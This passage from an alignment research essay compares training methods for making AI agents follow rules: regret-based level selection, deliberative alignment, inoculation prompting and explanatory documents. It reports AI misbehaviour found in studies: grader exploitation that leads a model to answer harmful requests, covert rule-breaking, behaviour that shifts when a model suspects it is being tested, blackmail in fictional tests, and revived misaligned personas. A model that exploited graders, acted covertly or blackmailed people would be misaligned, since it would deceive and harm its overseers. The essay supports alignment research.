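The third step is the weakest, because a penalty in the reward need not become a penalty in the network's calculation. In the first email network described earlier, the score *z* contains no term for the value of the deal, so the network withholds private content 99.3% of the time whether the deal is worth 1 or 10. If no training deal is worth more than 4, that network does as well in training as one that weighs each deal against the penalty. So we cannot tell from the training record whether a network weighs the gain or excludes it. Baum and colleagues partly accept this. They say that their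 claim concerns what the objective encodes and selects for, and that something like a constraint might emerge inside a network.

We can still draw the narrower conclusion that the reward does not favour excluding the gain over weighing it, and that it favours weighing if some training deals are worth more than the penalty. At least one model has broken its rule when rewarded for doing so. Baum and colleagues describe an experiment in which Qi and others (2026) trained a model in environments where it could exploit the scoring. Afterwards, the model answered harmful requests 29% of the time when a visible grader rewarded answering, compared with 0.7% before the training, even though it acknowledged in its reasoning that it should refuse. But this training had taught the model to exploit graders, so the result is weak evidence of how a more typical model treats its rules.

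Baum and colleagues also concede that their argument about penalties does not cover supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses or documents, because this training does not penalize violations. For rules that no gain should outweigh, they propose removing the agent's option to violate them, for example by denying it the access or permissions it would need to do so.

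Designers can't always do that, since an agent that writes emails can disclose a secret by paraphrasing it. They may still want to influence the agent's motive. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum and colleagues borrow a comparison from the philosopher Elliott Sober that suggests what this would take. A sieve that lets only small balls through will let through green ones if the small balls happen to be green, but it does not select for colour. Similarly, training can select for a motive only if the motive affects something that training responds to.

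### Levels that pull the goals apart

The most direct method is to train on situations where pursuing the intended goal earns a different score from pursuing its rivals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies what happens when such situations are rare. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is outside its usual corner in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99, while a mouse that seeks the cheese averages 1. Training seldom finds the exact optimum. If it stops within 0.02 of the best average, it could produce either mouse.

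The proposed remedy uses regret, the best return possible in a level minus the return the agent gets. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is not in the corner. A second program, called the adversary, chooses the training levels and gives the agent more of those with high regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese is therefore trained more often in mazes where it misses the reward by doing so.

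The ideal version of this method minimises the agent's regret under the worst mix of levels the adversary could choose. If the agent can see the whole level, the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0, because some policy gets the best possible return on every level. An agent with a worst-case regret of at most 0.02 is therefore within 0.02 of the best return on any mix of those levels, including the mix it meets in use. The corner-seeking mouse has a worst-case regret of 1, far above 0.02.

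The researchers tried practical versions in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game. With levels drawn at random, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and keys games unless about 10% of the training levels separated the goals. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. Choosing levels by regret lowered the share needed in most cases. In the corner game, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The most flexible adversary, which could also edit levels, did well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

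That last result required a program that calculated the best possible return for each level. A more realistic adversary has to estimate it, for instance from the highest return that any attempt has achieved. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level, but has never opened more than one and still opens one each time. Its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0, which gives the adversary no reason to use the level again. In the keys game, training with the editing adversary and estimated regret did worse than training on random levels.

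These experiments are good evidence that the agent's motive changed, if "motive" means only what the agent's choices depend on. In one test, the researchers kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and tried 122 positions for the cheese. Agents trained by the more advanced methods succeeded in more of these positions, so the cheese's location guided them over a wider range.

The method assumes that the reward is reliable in the levels that separate the goals, but this assumption fails for conditional compliance. Suppose the email agent can close a deal worth 1 only by disclosing something the reviewer would miss. An agent that withholds the message earns 0, so its regret is 1. An adversary that selects for high regret would choose more such episodes, which would train the agent to disclose.

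### Reasoning from a written rule

Designers can write down the rule and teach the agent to reason from it, instead of leaving the agent to infer a goal from scores. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a similar procedure. The researchers show gpt-oss-20b a constitution, a document of rules for a model, and have it answer questions that one of the rules applies to. They keep only answers and reasoning that are consistent with the constitution. They then remove the constitution from the prompts and train on the remaining text, so that a model learns to reason from the rules without seeing them in the prompt. Finally, they run 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which another model scores each answer against the constitution.

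Unlike the imitation stage, the last stage penalizes violations of the rules. The judge in that stage uses the same rules, so even a model that aims only for a high score has a reason to learn them.

Schoen and others (2025) used deliberative alignment to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to scheme. Baum and colleagues report that o3's rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, with a similar fall for o4-mini. The 26 evaluations differed from the training tasks, so o3 had learned more than a list of correct answers. Some rare but serious failures remained.

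Over the same training, the share of cases in which o3 said it might be in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Schoen and others also found that the models took fewer covert actions when they were made more aware of evaluation, and more when they were made less aware. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models believing more often that they were being tested.

Stated awareness cannot explain much of the drop in covert actions, though. If both percentages describe the same set of episodes, the additional statements of awareness appeared in 2.2% of them. Even if all of those episodes would otherwise have contained a covert action, the rate would have fallen only from 13.0% to 10.8%. Something else must explain the remaining 10.4 points. The model could have been aware without saying so, since models often leave out of their reasoning things that influence their answers. Or o3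 may have come to follow the rule in many more situations.

A reference to the rule in o3's reasoning would not establish why it complies. Baum and colleagues note that a policy that treats a written rule as authoritative behaves the same as one that follows the rule only when doing so is advantageous, wherever someone would notice a departure. Schoen and others found a large change in conduct that carried over to new tasks, but a changed belief about testing may have contributed, and their evidence does not show a changed motive.

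### Changing the instruction instead of the reward

Sometimes designers know that their reward or examples will encourage something bad, but cannot practically correct them. With inoculation prompting, they leave the bad examples in place but ask for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, then remove this request when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary prompts, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

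Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general habits less. A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model shows a trait with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ + φ)), where θ is its general tendency and φ is the influence of the prompt. When the model learns to imitate an example of the trait, the change in θ is proportional to 1 minus the probability it already gave the trait. Let θ start at −4.

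| Training prompt | φ | Probability of the trait | Push on θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 1.8% | 0.982 |
| Asks for the trait | 8 | 98.2% | 0.018 |

The push on the general tendency is about 55 times weaker when the prompt asks for the trait, but the trait still appears whenever something makes φ large.

Tan and colleagues tested the explanation by first teaching a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish. A matching prompt for Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

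In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that prompts that brought out an unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to be better at preventing the model from learning it. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four comparisons. The method could be sensitive to wording. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

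One of their experiments resembles the problem of the green label. They trained models to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. They then tested the models on data with the opposite pattern. A model trained in the usual way relied on mentions of ambiance and did badly. A model whose training prompts included the statement that reviews about ambiance score higher did much better, and the best such prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.

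The test reversed the misleading cue, so it provides some evidence that the inoculated model's scores depended on the right feature. But when Wichers and colleagues put an instruction to favour ambiance back into the prompt, the inoculated model relied on the cue more than the ordinary model did. Inoculation changed when the model used the cue but did not remove its ability or readiness to use it.

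### What the old prompt can bring back

In 2025, Betley and others found that a model trained to write insecure code without warning its users may also lie, praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that training on the bad code makes the model more likely to act like the kind of character who would write it. An inoculation prompt gives a different reason for the code, such as that someone asked for it.

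Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that MacDiarmid and others (2025) used inoculation to substantially reduce emergent misalignment in one of Anthropic's reinforcement learning set-ups. Dubiński and colleagues then asked what misalignment remains after such a success. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, among many harmless examples. Without inoculation, it later gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the formatting from those examples. With the training prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time.

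When Dubiński and colleagues restored that prompt, the rate in the successfully inoculated models rose to nearly 100%. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back up to 90% of the time in some models and never in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back at a substantial rate. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only prompts very close to it revived the persona, so the size of the problem varies a good deal with the inoculation prompt.

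If inoculation had taught the models that the persona was acceptable when someone asked for it, an instruction never to adopt one should have suppressed it. The models seem to have connected the persona partly with the wording of the prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar effect with an invented word as the cue. Negating the prompt often still produced misaligned behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when the network activity they produce is closer to the activity under the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than comparing the texts alone.

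In reinforcement learning, unlike in these experiments, the model produces its own training answers. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers. Given the same prompt after training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Milder and opposite versions of the prompt no longer had any effect. Training on a model's own answers also reduced misaligned answers in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced them but did not eliminate them.

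Adding good examples can hide a bad tendency in much the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary tests, but 25.0% of the time when a prompt asked it to put its answers in a code template.

Inoculation can therefore greatly change how a model behaves under ordinary prompts, and some of the change may come from how it interprets what its instructions allow. Related prompts easily revive the old behaviour, which is evidence against a general change of motive.

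### Documents that explain the rule

Designers can also train a model on text that explains why a rule exists. The model learns to predict this text as it did any other, with no score for good or bad acts. Designers hope that a model trained to continue stories and explanations about an honest assistant will continue its own conversations in the same way.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training methods Anthropic tried after models from several companies blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. According to Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, training on prompts very similar to the blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve the model's results on a separate, broader assessment. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems improved alignment, although this material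 looked nothing like the tests. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and the best methods also taught the model to explain why some actions were better than others.

Anthropic also reports that such documents and stories reduced misaligned behaviour in its tests by more than a factor of three. In another test, it took several small models with different earlier training and gave them all reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The models that began better aligned stayed better aligned throughout, so the effect of the earlier training lasted through at least one later round of reinforcement learning.

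After training on the blackmail test itself, the model improved on that test and little else, as it would if it had only learned not to blackmail engineers. The explanatory training produced wider improvement, as one would expect if it had changed what the model's choices depend on.

The training could also have changed the model's beliefs about what its developers want. A model can learn from a constitution which answers its graders are likely to prefer, and a reward-seeker could use that information in tests that look nothing like the documents. To separate these possibilities, designers could give two copies of the model further documents that differ only in their descriptions of what graders reward. If the copies then behaved differently, beliefs about reward would be part of the explanation. Højmark and colleagues have used this kind of belief change to measure reward-seeking.

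Training a model on a statement also does not guarantee that the model will act on it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training on documents could have the same effect as an inoculation prompt. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 invented documents, which presented exploiting a faulty score as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find the fault. This training did not protect the model from emergent misalignment when it learned to exploit scores. The documents may have changed what the model could say about exploitation without changing how it interpreted its own exploitation.

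A better test of whether an explanation has become the agent's reason for acting would use cases in which the rule and its purpose conflict. Suppose the email agent learns from documents that it should keep messages private because disclosure can harm their writers. The designers could then give it a message whose writer is in danger and would be safer if the agent alerted someone. An agent that had learned only to withhold messages would stay silent, while one that withheld them to protect their writers would alert someone. The test requires that the agent understand the danger and that the documents not already cover such a case.
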